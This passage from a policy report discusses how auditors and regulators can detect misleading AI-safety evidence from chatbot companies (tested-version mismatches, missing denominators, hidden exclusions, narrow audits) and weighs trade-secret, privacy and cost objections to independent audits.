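| Hand-picked transcripts | No rule for selecting them, and nearly all end well | A random sample that the reviewer draws |
| A test of the wrong version | The model name, date or settings don't match the release records | A repeat of the test on the live product |
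| A missing denominator | A count without a total, or a percentage fall without a starting rate | The number of users, conversations and relevant cases |
| Undisclosed exclusions | Totals that don't match the company's other figures | A count at each step from all conversations to the final sample |
| A narrow audit presented as general approval | "Independently audited", with no mention of scope | The full scope, and a list of what the auditor left out |

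Test results can mislead when the tested version differs from the one released. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, to a popular public ranking where users vote for the better of two replies. It came second, but the downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta had labelled the first version experimental, yet many readers assumed its rank applied to the released model. A safety test can mislead in the same way if the company runs it with a stricter system prompt than users get.

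Exclusions are the hardest of these faults to spot, because the missing conversations are not in the evidence. One check is to compare figures the company produced for different purposes. If it reports on 4.1 million teenage conversations in March, but its usage figures imply 6 million, it should be able to explain the other 1.9 million, which might be temporary chats.

An auditor could also plant 50 chats from ordinary accounts during the month, using temporary mode, attachments and several languages, and then look for them in the dataset the company samples from. If all the temporary chats are missing, the auditor has found an exclusion. If all 50 are there, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 6% of similar chats are missing. The auditor must not tell the company which accounts it used until it has the dataset.

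None of these faults proves that a company meant to mislead. Analysts use averages out of habit, and an engineer may have excluded conversations with attachments because the classifier couldn't read them. The regulator should first ask for the missing figure. A company that supplies it within a week has probably made an ordinary mistake, but one that had the figure and left it out of several reports should explain why.

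### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies object that outsiders could expose valuable or dangerous information. A classifier's exact instructions, for example, could help users evade it and competitors copy it. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions. Under the Digital Services Act, a company can ask the regulator to amend a data request that threatens its trade secrets, but it has to propose another way to provide what the researchers need. A company may be embarrassed for parents to learn that its crisis filter misses 20% of cases, but it is hard to see why such a failure rate would be a trade secret.

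The privacy objection is stronger. A teenager who confided in a chatbot didn't agree to let an auditor read the conversation, even with her name removed. Auditors can reduce the intrusion by starting with staged accounts, which contain no real users' conversations, and turning to real conversations only for questions that staged ones can't answer, such as how common a problem is. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but a summary can leave out the sentence that made a reply dangerous, so someone independent has to read the original in the most serious cases. A company that already lets its own staff and contractors review chats can't easily argue that one more confidential reader is unacceptable, but it should tell users that an independent auditor may read their conversations.

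Paying for an independent check is a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. If two clinicians each read the same 3,000 conversations at five minutes per conversation, the work takes 500 hours in total and costs $75,000 at $150 an hour. That would be negligible for OpenAI but would take 15% of the revenue of a companion app that earns $500,000 a year. Desai warns that smaller firms could be priced out, and recommends matching the requirements to the risk. A regulator could give small companies a shared set of test scripts and ask for a full audit only if the results are poor. Exempting them altogether would be a mistake, because a small app for lonely teenagers may be riskier per user than a general-purpose chatbot.
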